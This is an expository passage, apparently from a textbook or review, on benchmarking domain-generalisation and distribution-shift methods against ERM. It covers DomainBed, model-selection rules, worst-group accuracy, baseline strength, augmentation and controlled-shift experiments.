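Yao and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues report 73.2%, and Qiao and Low report 86.7%. The method and the dataset have the same names each time, so apart from chance, the 23-point range must come from other choices, such as the network, its tuning and the rule for when to stop training. A new method that scores 80% would be about 16 points better than the lowest of these figures but about 7 points worse than the highest. To find out what a new method adds, researchers have to make these choices the same for that method and for ERM.

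### The procedure

The best-known protocol is DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote to compare ERM with eight other methods on seven image datasets. It holds out one domain for testing, trains on the rest, and repeats this for every domain. The steps are:

1. Fix the data splits. DomainBed divides each domain at random into 80% for training or final testing and 20% for choosing between models.
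2. Fix the network, its starting weights and the base augmentation. Every method fine-tunes the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with the same crops, flips and colour changes. (The two datasets of handwritten digits use a smaller network and no augmentation.)
3. Give every method the same search. For each method and test domain, DomainBed trains 20 models with randomly drawn hyperparameters. For example, the learning rate is $10^u$, with $u$ uniform between −5 and −3.5.
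4. Choose one of the 20 models by a rule stated in advance.
5. Repeat everything with new random choices. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, with new splits, hyperparameters and initial weights, which took 45,900 networks.
6. Report the mean of the repetitions and its standard error.

Many studies save computation at the fifth step. Yang and colleagues, for example, search over 16 settings for each method and rerun only the best one with three random seeds. If the search happened to draw unusually good hyperparameters for a method, all three runs benefit, and the reported spread across them doesn't reflect that luck.

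The sixth step does not cover how much a method's results vary across test domains. *DGSAM* (2025), a paper on a new training method, notes that DomainBed averages over these domains, and also reports the standard deviation across them. This standard deviation measures variation between domains, rather than uncertainty in the average.

Giving each method 20 trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning, because a method with two extra hyperparameters has more combinations to cover. Tuning also depends on the ranges searched. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list a range of 1 to 10,000 for mixup's $\alpha$, although Zhang and colleagues found that 0.1 to 0.4 worked on ImageNet. With values from the larger range, most trials would train on nearly even blends. The listed range may be a misprint, since the one for Group DRO also disagrees with their sample code.

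DomainBed's baseline also differs slightly from the ERM defined earlier, because it fills each training batch with equal numbers of examples from every training domain. When the training domains are PACS photos, paintings and sketches, each of the 1,670 photos therefore counts about 2.4 times as much as each of the 3,929 sketches.

### Three rules for choosing a model

Choosing among 20 models is difficult in domain generalisation because the developer has no data from the domain that matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete, and they implement three rules. Suppose the test domain is PACS sketches and the training domains are photos, paintings and cartoons:

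- **Training-domain validation.** Pool the 20% set aside from photos, paintings and cartoons, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on it. This assumes that sketches are similar enough to the training styles for the ranking to carry over.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** For each hyperparameter setting, train three models, each without one of the three training styles, and test each model on the style it lacked. Choose the setting with the best average and retrain on all three styles. This assumes that training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains.
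- **Test-domain validation.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on the 20% set aside from sketches. DomainBed allows one look per hyperparameter setting and considers only the final state of each model.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark methods, because it needs data that the developer wouldn't have. It does show whether a search produced a good model that the other selection rules failed to pick.

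Training-domain validation is still in use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) sets aside 20% of each training domain, keeps the checkpoint (a saved state of the network) with the highest average validation accuracy, and averages results over three seeds. Papers do not always name the selection rules consistently. *DGSAM* uses validation data from the training domains but calls this "leave-one-out cross-validation", so it is safer to check which data was used to select the model than to rely on the name.

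### How the rule can decide the comparison

DomainBed's version of Coloured MNIST is close to the two-cue example. A digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time in every domain, but its colour agrees 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. A model that learns to follow colour in the first two domains should score about 10% on the third.

One of the methods in DomainBed is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. With the third domain held out, the accuracies were:

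| Selection rule | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The search over IRM's hyperparameters produced models that mostly ignored colour. But colour is the better cue in both training domains, so these models have lower validation accuracy there and the first two rules reject them. IRM's advantage over ERM is zero or 35 points, depending on the rule. Comparing IRM under test-domain validation with ERM under training-domain validation would give a meaningless gain of 55 points.

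Leave-one-domain-out validation can also select a much worse model. When the first domain of Coloured MNIST is the test domain, ERM scores 72.7% with training-domain validation but 46.0% with leave-one-domain-out. The two remaining domains have opposite relations between colour and label, so a model that learns colour in one scores very badly on the other, and a model that has learned almost nothing scores higher. Averaged over all seven datasets, leave-one-domain-out lowered ERM's score by 3.2 points compared with training-domain validation, but without Coloured MNIST the drop was only 0.8 points.

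Changing the validation set can change how a method compares with ERM, even without any data from the test domain. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, first train a network to recognise which domain an image comes from, given its label. They then pair each validation image with one that has similar domain features but a different label. For example, they pair a red digit with another red digit that has the other label, so colour no longer predicts the label in the resulting set.

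Li and colleagues compared ERM with VREx, which penalises differences in risk between training domains. Under ordinary validation, ERM averaged 51.5% accuracy over the three domains of Coloured MNIST and VREx averaged 51.8%. Balanced validation raised these averages to 58.2% and 65.1%, with no change to the training method. When Li and colleagues also balanced the training batches, VREx's lead disappeared, with ERM reaching 71.2% and VREx 70.6%. Balancing assumes that features identifying the domain shouldn't affect the label, which is true of colour here but would be wrong for habitat in wildlife photos.

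No rule that uses only training domains can always pick the best model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, with an argument similar to Ben-David and colleagues' for domain adaptation. If two models disagree on some input, either one could do better on a test domain made up of that input, and the training data would be the same in both cases.

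The choice of checkpoint also matters within a single training run. Liu and colleagues saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 runs, and in 391 of the runs, more than one checkpoint came within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy. When they chose among these near-ties by the quality of the predicted probabilities, the selected checkpoint changed in 264 runs. Accuracy on the test domain fell in 118 of those runs, by a point or more in 76. On the two datasets they hadn't used to develop the rule, accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points, which could be chance. A one-point difference between single runs of two methods may therefore come only from which checkpoint was kept in each run.

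Liu and colleagues also show that choosing checkpoints by calibration error alone, though plausible, can fail badly. Calibration error measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from its actual success rates. When they used this rule on OfficeHome, they got the network from before fine-tuning in 94% of runs, and average accuracy on the test domains was 2.6%. A network that spreads its probability almost evenly over 65 classes is well calibrated because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

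### Who has group labels, and when

Under subpopulation shift, the groups at risk do occur in the training data, so a developer who has labelled the groups can measure worst-group accuracy directly. Yang and colleagues separate three settings:

| Group labels available | What training can use | What selection can use |
|---|---|---|
| In training and validation data | Groups, as in Group DRO | Worst-group accuracy |
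| In validation data only | Guesses about rare groups, for example from a first model's mistakes | Worst-group accuracy |
| Nowhere | The same guesses, or classes in place of groups | A stand-in, such as worst-class accuracy |

If one paper trains Group DRO with group labels and tunes ERM without them, the two models differ in the information used as well as in method. The same method name can also refer to different procedures in different settings. When group labels are unavailable, Yang and colleagues use classes as the groups in group-based methods, and their scores for LISA and mixup are then identical on all 12 datasets. These scores don't measure how well LISA works when the developer knows the groups.

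A developer who has group labels for the validation set could also use them for training, by retraining the model's last layer on a group-balanced part of that set. A method that uses these labels only for tuning should therefore outperform this simple alternative as well as ERM.

To measure how much accuracy is lost without any group labels, Yang and colleagues tracked many models during training and applied several stopping rules to each. They compared the worst-group accuracy under each rule with that of the best possible choice. In the table below, CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, and balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies.

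| Stop at the highest... | Average loss, six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 points | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2.7 points | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a rare group hardly affects it. Worst-class accuracy needs no group labels and works well if the group at risk belongs to a class on which the model performs poorly as a whole, as blond men do in CelebA. The difference between 15.0 and 1.8 points is larger than many gains that papers report for new methods.

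Worst-class accuracy can still miss a failure completely. On Waterbirds data with the training proportions, a classifier that looks only at the background has a worst-class accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Waterbirds is not among the six datasets in this comparison.

### How much of a winner's lead is luck?

Suppose 20 methods are equally good, and a benchmark measures each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard error of 1 point. The probability that all 20 errors are below $z$ is $\Phi(z)^{20}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\varphi$ for its density, the expected value of the largest error is

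$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 20\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{19}\,dz \approx 1.87.$$

The best of the 20 will therefore look about 1.9 points better than the average, even though no method is better than any other. If ERM is one of the 20, its own expected error is zero, so the winner will also appear to beat ERM by 1.9 points on average. The expected lead grows slowly with the number of methods:

| Equally good methods | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
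|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

Real errors aren't independent, because all the methods are tested on the same images. If the correlation between any two methods' errors is 0.5, the lead is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5}$, which reduces it to 1.3 points.

The search budget has to be equal for the same reason. If researchers choose hyperparameters on the test data and all settings are equally good, a method with 20 trials will look 0.7 standard errors better than one with 5. Choosing on separate validation data removes most of this bias from the test score, but the winning validation score will still be too high.

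A simple remedy is to rerun the winning method and ERM with new seeds and report only the new runs. On average, this removes any lead that came from lucky seeds. However, new seeds don't change the test images, so they can't reduce the sampling error for a small group such as CelebA's blond men.

Standard errors based on three runs are also rough. If two methods each have three runs and a standard error of 1 point, the gap between them must be about 3.9 points to be significant at the 95% level in a conventional t-test. This threshold applies to a single comparison planned in advance, so the best of 20 methods would need a larger gap.

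Some gaps are too large to be explained by luck. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that inconsistent evaluation had exaggerated the progress of methods that combine data such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, they retested ERM and eight specialised methods, giving each the default settings plus 10 random trials, and they describe most of the gains over ERM as marginal. But in diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. If all nine methods were equally good, the best would be expected to lead by 1.5 standard errors, so luck would typically produce an 8.3-point gap only if the standard error were above 5 points.

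### Weak baselines inflate gains

A comparison can follow every step above and still overstate a new method's benefit, because the shared training recipe may be poor. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, improved the recipe without changing the basic objective. They trained until validation accuracy stopped improving, then retrained on the training and validation data together. They also started from better pretrained weights, averaged the network's weights over the course of training, and made some smaller changes. Together, these changes raised average accuracy on five DomainBed datasets from 64.2% to 68.9%.

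Removing weight averaging lowered the score the most, by 3.0 points. Removing the better starting weights lowered it by 1.3 points, and skipping the retraining on all the data lowered it by 1.2.

Teterwak and colleagues also report what three published methods add to each baseline. SWAD averages weights over a chosen stretch of training, DIWA averages the weights of many separately trained networks, and MIRO keeps the network's features close to those it had after pretraining.

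| Added method | Gain over ERM | Gain over ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.7 points | 0.3 points |
| MIRO | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| DIWA | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

(For SWAD, the ERM++ models are those without retraining on the validation data, which SWAD needs for itself.)

Most of the three methods' apparent advantage over ERM is therefore available from a simpler recipe. A shorter version of ERM++ scores 68.4%, while DIWA with ordinary ERM scores 68.0% and needs about 15 times as much training computation. This doesn't show that the three methods are useless, because ERM++ already includes weight averaging, which SWAD and DIWA partly repeat.

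The comparison with ERM++ isn't entirely neutral either. With the usual starting weights, ERM++ scores 67.6%, slightly below the 68.1% of the best earlier combination, MIRO with SWAD. Teterwak and colleagues also justify their choice of starting weights by accuracy on the benchmark's test domains, which is a mild form of test-domain selection.

The starting weights alone can change the result substantially. With four sets of ImageNet weights for the same ResNet-50, Teterwak and colleagues obtained averages from 62.3% to 68.4%. The lowest-scoring set had a higher ImageNet accuracy than the highest-scoring set, so ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the order. For large pretrained models, *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds the usual benchmarks too easy, possibly because they overlap with the models' pretraining data.

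### Augmentation hidden in the baseline

Using the same base augmentation for every method makes comparisons between training objectives fair, but it makes augmentation methods harder to compare with ERM. DomainBed's ERM already uses random crops, flips and colour jitter, and converts 10% of images to greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz name strong augmentation as one of four likely reasons why their ERM beat previously published results. Any gain from mixup over this baseline is therefore only what mixup adds to standard augmentation, as in the ImageNet comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

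The overlap can be large if the base augmentation suits the shift. Colour jitter and grey images make a model less dependent on colour, which may help with differences in tissue staining and with pencil sketches. A method that varies stain colours will therefore show a smaller gain over ERM with these augmentations than over ERM with unaltered images, even if the method's model is equally good in both comparisons.

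Augmentation can also enter through the starting weights. Teterwak and colleagues chose weights from a network trained on ImageNet with AugMix, which scored 1.8 points higher than the standard weights. A model that starts from these weights has already learned from AugMix images, even if fine-tuning uses no augmentation.

DomainBed leaves the digit datasets unaugmented because their designers know exactly what changes between domains. Rotating the training images would teach a model to ignore the rotation that a rotated-digit benchmark tests, and random recolouring would do the same for colour on Coloured MNIST. For photographs, the most informative design compares at least three models that start from the same weights and are tuned separately: one without augmentation, one with the base augmentation, and one with the new method added to the base augmentation. A fourth model, with only the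 new method, would show whether the two are substitutes.

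## What do experiments with controlled shifts find?

Benchmarks such as PACS have a fixed shift that depends on how the data was collected. If a method beats ERM on one benchmark and loses on another, the reason could be the type of shift, its size, or something unrelated, such as the number of classes. When experimenters know the attributes of every image, they can separate these explanations by choosing which images go into the training set and changing one aspect of the shift at a time.

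### Building a shift from known attributes

In coloured dSprites, where the usual task is to name the shape, three shapes and three colours make nine combinations. Wiles and colleagues build three shifts from these images, and a number $N$ sets the degree of the shift:

| Shift | Training images |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | All images from three matched pairs, with a different colour for each shape, plus $N$ images in which colour and shape are independent |
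| Attribute imbalance | All red and green images, plus $N$ blue ones |
| Attribute generalisation | All red and green images, and no blue ones ($N = 0$) |

The test set contains the nine combinations in equal numbers. A smaller $N$ makes the shift stronger, because the training set has fewer examples of what the model is tested on. Under spurious correlation, $N$ must be at least 1, because without any exceptions to the correlation, "name the shape" and "name the colour" would fit the training data equally well, which is the underspecification problem again.

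A classifier that uses only colour fails here much as the background classifier does on Waterbirds. When $N$ is small, it classifies almost every training image correctly, but in the test set it is right only on the three matched pairs and scores 33%, no better than guessing.

The same method works on real photographs if someone has recorded a suitable attribute. For example, Wiles and colleagues create a spurious correlation in iWildCam by taking each animal's pictures only from the location where it appears most often.

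### Holding out subclasses

An attribute can also be a finer version of the label. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones and used the original classes as subpopulations. In their Living-17 task, a model learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and is tested on polar bears and brown bears. They built four tasks, each with 13 to 30 broad classes and 4 to 20 subclasses per class, and randomly assigned half of the subclasses to training and half to testing. They call this subpopulation shift, but in Yang and colleagues' terms it is attribute generalisation, because no test subclass occurs in training.

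The broad classes in such a test may not be visually coherent, in which case nobody could generalise from one half to the other. Santurkar and colleagues checked this by giving people a similar task. Annotators saw example images from two unnamed groups and then sorted new images into them. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the new images came from unseen subclasses, whereas the accuracy of standard models trained by ERM fell by more than 30% in most cases. In two-class versions of the tasks, the best model was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subclasses but less accurate on unseen ones.

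Santurkar and colleagues then tried four changes to training. Three were familiar: erasing parts of the images, adding random noise and repainting the images in other styles. The fourth, adversarial training, changes each image's pixels, within a small limit, in the way that most increases the current model's loss.

They compared the results by relative accuracy, which is accuracy on unseen subclasses divided by accuracy on familiar ones. Erasing and adversarial training helped, but no method raised relative accuracy by more than a few percentage points, and sometimes accuracy on familiar subclasses fell. A model can have higher relative accuracy than another while making more mistakes on both sets. For example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar subclasses and 60% on unseen ones has a relative accuracy of 67%, while a model with 80% and 56% has 70%. Some of the altered models were slightly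 more accurate on unseen subclasses, so not all the gains in relative accuracy came with more mistakes on both sets.

The benefit was larger when Santurkar and colleagues retrained the last layer on images of the unseen subclasses. On Living-17, adversarially trained models then classified the new subclasses almost as accurately as they had originally classified the familiar ones. This suggests that adversarial training produced features that work for new animals, but that a classifier fitted to the old animals doesn't combine them correctly. But a developer couldn't retrain the layer this way without data from the new subclasses. Models trained on stylised images did consistently worse after retraining, perhaps because texture helps to identify many of these objects.

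These results come from small ResNets with little tuning, and stronger settings might have done better. But large gains would be surprising, since hiding part of a black bear or slightly changing its pixels doesn't make it look more like a polar bear.

### Which methods do best under which shift?

In 2021, Wiles and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 19 methods on six datasets, training more than 85,000 models. Besides dSprites, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, they used Shapes3D (computer-drawn objects in a room), MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys). They ran every setting with five random seeds.

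The methods included heuristic augmentation, which uses hand-designed alterations such as crops, RandAugment and AugMix. They also included CycleGAN translation and several methods that try to remove domain information from a network's features. The most successful of these feature methods was DANN, which trains the features so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from.

Averaged over datasets, the leading methods differed by type of shift:

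| Shift | Best | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN translation | Pretraining on ImageNet; crops with colour jitter |
| Attribute imbalance | Pretraining on ImageNet | CycleGAN translation; crops with colour jitter; most methods that remove domain information |
| Attribute generalisation | Pretraining on ImageNet; crops with colour jitter | DANN; CycleGAN translation; other heuristic augmentation |

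CycleGAN's lead under spurious correlation makes sense because it can translate images into the combinations that the training set lacks, such as red and green ellipses when nearly all ellipses are blue. However, it requires a colour label for each training image, whereas crops and pretraining don't.

The baseline in this comparison was also stronger than plain ERM. Wiles and colleagues trained it by sampling images with rare attribute values more often, so CycleGAN's advantage can't come from rebalancing alone. However, they tried 12 hyperparameter settings for CycleGAN and three for the baseline. The extra trials probably don't explain the whole advantage, because IRM also had 12 settings and didn't show a similar gain.

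No method was best in every case, and results differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under attribute generalisation, pretraining did best on the synthetic datasets, and augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17. On iWildCam, the best choices were a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and a basic fully connected network, both without any special training method.

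The choice of label also matters. When Wiles and colleagues trained models to predict colour in dSprites and held out a shape, every method scored almost perfectly. The images were the same, and the test again used an attribute value absent from training, but colour is so easy to compute that no method needed to rely on shape.

They also shrank the training sets while keeping the rare attribute values at 0.1% of the images. Heuristic augmentation did poorly on the smaller sets, but pretraining and CycleGAN translation still helped.

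### What happens when shifts occur together?

A wildlife camera at a new location may record both an unfamiliar background and a different mix of animals. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) therefore combined the three shifts in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. In one dSprites setting, each shape has its own colour in training, and the purple background appears only in the test data.

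The study used five datasets with recorded attributes: dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. It used three attributes besides the label in each dataset, which gives 9 ways to apply a single shift, 18 ways to apply two shifts to different attributes, and 6 ways to apply all three. These 33 settings on each of the five datasets, plus three unmodified real benchmarks, make 168 pairs of training and test sets. The study tested 26 methods on these pairs and trained over 100,000 models.

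Jeon and colleagues found that spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by attribute generalisation and then attribute imbalance. Adding a second shift usually lowered accuracy further, but adding either of the other two to a spurious correlation made almost no difference. A spurious correlation alone was also harder than the other two shifts combined. They based this ranking mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the training sets the same size for every shift.

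Their average accuracies, in per cent, show how the main families of methods compared. "Real" refers to iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW. The last is a set of satellite images in which the test images come from later years and the mix of regions varies.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
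| Plain ResNet50 (a larger network) | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Heuristic augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Methods against spurious correlations | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Worst-group methods | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Methods for a single training domain | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Methods that seek invariant features | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

(The table leaves out large pretrained models that classified the images without further training.)

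Jeon and colleagues conclude that heuristic augmentation performs best overall on both synthetic and real data, and their controlled experiments support this. Heuristic augmentation raised ResNet18's average by 7.4 points when training started from scratch and by 2.2 points when it started from ImageNet weights. The adversarial augmentation of Volpi and colleagues, a method for a single training domain, raised the average by only half a point from scratch and lowered it by 1.3 points with pretraining.

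The support is much weaker on real data. Networks trained from scratch with heuristic augmentation scored 2.7 points below plain ResNet18 on average. With pretraining, they scored 6.7 points above it, but part of this gain may come from a larger network. Jeon and colleagues specify ResNet18 as the common network for the controlled datasets, but on iWildCam they list the same memory use, 11,640 MiB, for ResNet50 and all four augmentation methods, and only 3,274 MiB for ResNet18. If the augmentation methods used ResNet50 on real data, they should be compared with plain ResNet50, which reduces the gain to half a point.

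The individual datasets make the same problem visible:

| Dataset | Starting weights | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Heuristic augmentation, average | Best trained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Random | 51.8 | 53.4 | 49.8 | SagNet, 54.7 |
| iWildCam | Pretrained | 59.5 | 66.8 | 66.3 | AutoAugment, 70.2 |
| fMoW | Random | 27.1 | 28.6 | 29.7 | AutoAugment, 31.6 |
| fMoW | Pretrained | 41.1 | 49.8 | 49.2 | Vision transformer, 51.7 |
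| Camelyon17 | Random | 82.8 | 75.9 | 74.2 | L2D, 86.3 |
| Camelyon17 | Pretrained | 84.4 | 86.8 | 89.4 | L2D, 94.9 |

AutoAugment is a heuristic method that uses a list of alterations found by automated search. SagNet trains a network to depend less on style, and L2D learns to restyle the training images. Average accuracy with heuristic augmentation was about half a point lower than with pretrained ResNet50 on iWildCam and fMoW, and 2.6 points higher on Camelyon17. The best method for each dataset in the table was also chosen from many after the results were known, so some of the winners' leads will be due to chance.

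### Does a method that helps with one shift help with others?

In controlled experiments, Jeon and colleagues found that a method that improved accuracy under one shift usually improved it under the others, even if it was designed for only one. Wiles and colleagues emphasise that the best method depends on the shift and the dataset, and that nobody can pick it in advance from the dataset alone.

These statements can be reconciled, because a method can beat the baseline under every shift without being the best under any. In the 2021 results, CycleGAN translation, pretraining and simple crops all helped, on average, under all three shifts, although their ranking differed between shifts. Both sets of results therefore suggest that some of the benefit carries over from one type of shift to another, at least for methods that add variety to the training images or start from better features.

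Results carry over much less reliably between datasets. L2D had the highest accuracy on Camelyon17, but when trained from scratch it scored 47.8% on iWildCam and 23.9% on fMoW, below plain ResNet18 on both. Jeon and colleagues base their conclusion about shifts on results averaged over five datasets, which removes this kind of variation. The average is therefore of limited use to a developer choosing a method for one dataset.

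The studies disagree more seriously about small training sets. Wiles and colleagues found that heuristic augmentation did poorly when data were scarce, but Jeon and colleagues found it best with very little data. Jeon and colleagues' training sets for spurious correlation had 65 images in Shapes3D and 227 in CelebA. When they repeated these experiments with up to three times as many images in Shapes3D and 0.5 to 1.5 times as many in CelebA, the overall pattern stayed similar.

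One possible reason is that the baselines differed. Wiles and colleagues compared augmentation with a network that was already shown rare attribute values more often, whereas Jeon and colleagues describe their baseline as ordinary ERM. Another is that "small" meant different things in the two studies. In the 2021 experiment the rare values made up 0.1% of the data, so a set of 1,000 images contained only one with a rare value. Flipping or recolouring that image may not add much. Neither explanation has direct experimental support.

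### Why did colour jitter hurt on Camelyon17 when stain jitter helped?

Wiles and colleagues also trained models with one RandAugment operation at a time, under attribute generalisation. No operation gave a strong boost on every dataset. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. Changing the colour helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 result seems odd, because Gao and colleagues raised accuracy on the unseen hospital by 25.3 points by varying the stain colours.

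The difference lies in which colours change together. Pathologists usually treat tissue with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the surroundings pink. If $o$ is a list of how strongly a pixel absorbs red, green and blue light, then approximately

$$o = c_H h + c_E e,$$

where $h$ and $e$ are the fixed colour profiles of the two dyes, and $c_H$ and $c_E$ are the amounts of each dye in the pixel. Stain jitter in its usual form works as follows:

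1. Calculate $c_H$ and $c_E$ for every pixel.
2. Draw a random scale $a$ and a random offset $b$ for each dye, and use them for the whole image.
3. Replace each amount $c$ with $ac + b$.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary colour image.

Suppose a nucleus has 0.8 units of haematoxylin and its surroundings have 0.2. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the amounts become 1.01 and 0.29. The slide looks as if another laboratory had stained it more heavily, but the nucleus still stands out. That contrast matters because the size, shape and crowding of nuclei help to identify a tumour.

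Generic colour augmentations are not based on how dyes stain tissue. RandAugment's usual colour operation blends an image with its greyscale version or exaggerates the difference between them. As the blend approaches greyscale, purple and pink pixels of the same brightness become indistinguishable, so the operation weakens a core feature along with the attribute. Other forms of colour jitter rotate the hue and can produce green tissue, which would not appear in any hospital's images. Wiles and colleagues suggest that learning to handle such unrealistic images wastes a model's capacity.

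Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison between the studies is indirect. Wiles and colleagues plot each operation's deviation from the mean, so "hurt" may only mean that colour did worse than the average operation. Gao and colleagues found that RandAugment as a whole raised accuracy on the unseen hospital by 10.1 points, so a generic list of operations can help on Camelyon17 even if some of them are unsuitable.

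Stain jitter also raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals, from 89.3% to 96.7%. On BirdCalls, colour jitter alone lowered the score on unseen microphones from 27.8% to 26.1%, but a developer who looked only at in-distribution results would have kept it, because that score rose from 70.0% to 73.8%.

### Do rankings change with the degree of shift?

Most benchmarks test only one degree of each shift. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) varied the degree by adding random noise to handwritten digits. They created ten noisy versions of the dataset, with the standard deviation of the noise rising from 0.08 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. They trained models by ERM and more than 20 other methods on the clean digits and the least noisy version, then tested them on the other nine.

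For each method, they took the three best of 20 models at noise level 4 and followed them to levels 5 and 6. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | Method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| Small convolutional network | mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 |
| Small convolutional network | CAD | 94.1 | 78.7 | 58.6 |
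| ResNet-50 | ERM | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | mixup | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50 | CAD | 78.8 | 50.6 | 30.5 |

(The mixup here blends images from different domains, and CAD discourages features that reveal the domain.)

With the small network, CAD was slightly ahead of mixup at level 4 and 5.4 points behind at level 5. The lead at level 4 was within the spread between models, so this is better evidence that a near-tie can become a clear gap than that the order reversed. Changing the network had a much larger effect. At level 5, mixup beat ERM by 36 points with the small network and trailed it by 35 with ResNet-50. Li and colleagues chose these models by their accuracy on noisy test data, which a developer wouldn't have, and the spread for mixup with ResNet-50 was 16 points, but the reversal is still hard to attribute to chance.

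To see why accuracy collapses so suddenly, Li and colleagues looked at which parts of an image influenced the predictions. In their examples, the ERM model relied on small local details, while the CAD model relied on the overall shape of the digit. Mild noise leaves the local details readable, but slightly stronger noise destroys them, so the accuracy of a model that depends on them drops suddenly.

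Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one either, so testing at one degree of shift can mislead about milder shifts as well as stronger ones. Training on clean and very noisy digits also protected models against intermediate noise. But when Li and colleagues rotated the digits instead, training on upright and strongly rotated ones could lower accuracy at small angles. For photographs darkened to imitate low light, adding moderately dark training images helped with milder darkness, while adding the darkest ones reduced accuracy even on the original photographs.

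### How far do uniform tests and synthetic images limit the conclusions?

Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues give every combination of attributes the same weight in their controlled test sets. This makes the results easy to interpret, but few real settings look like it. Suppose model A is right on 85% of images whatever their colour. Model B is right on 95% of images in which the colour matches the shape as it did in training, and on 60% of the rest. If a share $r$ of the images match, B's accuracy is

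$$0.95r + 0.60(1-r) = 0.60 + 0.35r.$$

On the uniform dSprites test, $r$ is 1/3, so B scores 72%, far below A. B is more accurate than A wherever $r$ exceeds 71%. The uniform test favours A because it removes the correlation completely, while in practice the correlation may only weaken.

A uniform average can also hide a failing group. A model that is always wrong on one of the nine combinations can still score 89%.

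The makeup of the test set may partly explain the finding that spurious correlation is the hardest shift. On dSprites, matching each shape with one colour leaves six of the nine combinations almost absent from training, so two thirds of the test images are unfamiliar. Leaving out one colour makes only one third of them unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attributes in CelebA have two values each, so both shifts affect half of the test images. Still, comparing the shifts themselves would require equalising these shares.

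Tests on synthetic images may overstate the benefits of heuristic augmentation in particular. In dSprites and Shapes3D, Jeon and colleagues vary the object's colour, the background's colour and the object's size. Colour changes and crops alter these properties and leave the shape recognisable, so the "generic" alterations happen to suit the shifts. SmallNORB is harder for these methods. Brightness changes may imitate its lighting, but no crop or recolouring shows a toy from another side. Jeon and colleagues were aware of the general problem and hesitated to create extra attributes by corrupting images, because some augmentation methods might address those corruptions directly.

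Controlled experiments on real photographs avoid some of this, but they offer less control and less data. A training set built from older women and younger men may also be unbalanced in properties that nobody recorded, such as skin tone. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, DeepFashion has only 80 test images, so each image changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, and an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 4.5 points in any one run.

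## Does any method beat ERM on image domains never seen in training?

The main alternatives to augmentation change the training objective instead of the images, using the fact that the training data come from several domains. A feature that predicts the label equally well in three hospitals may well do so in a fourth. Most comparisons with ERM include three methods built on this idea: invariant risk minimisation (IRM), CORAL and domain-adversarial training (DANN).

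### Three ways to use domain labels

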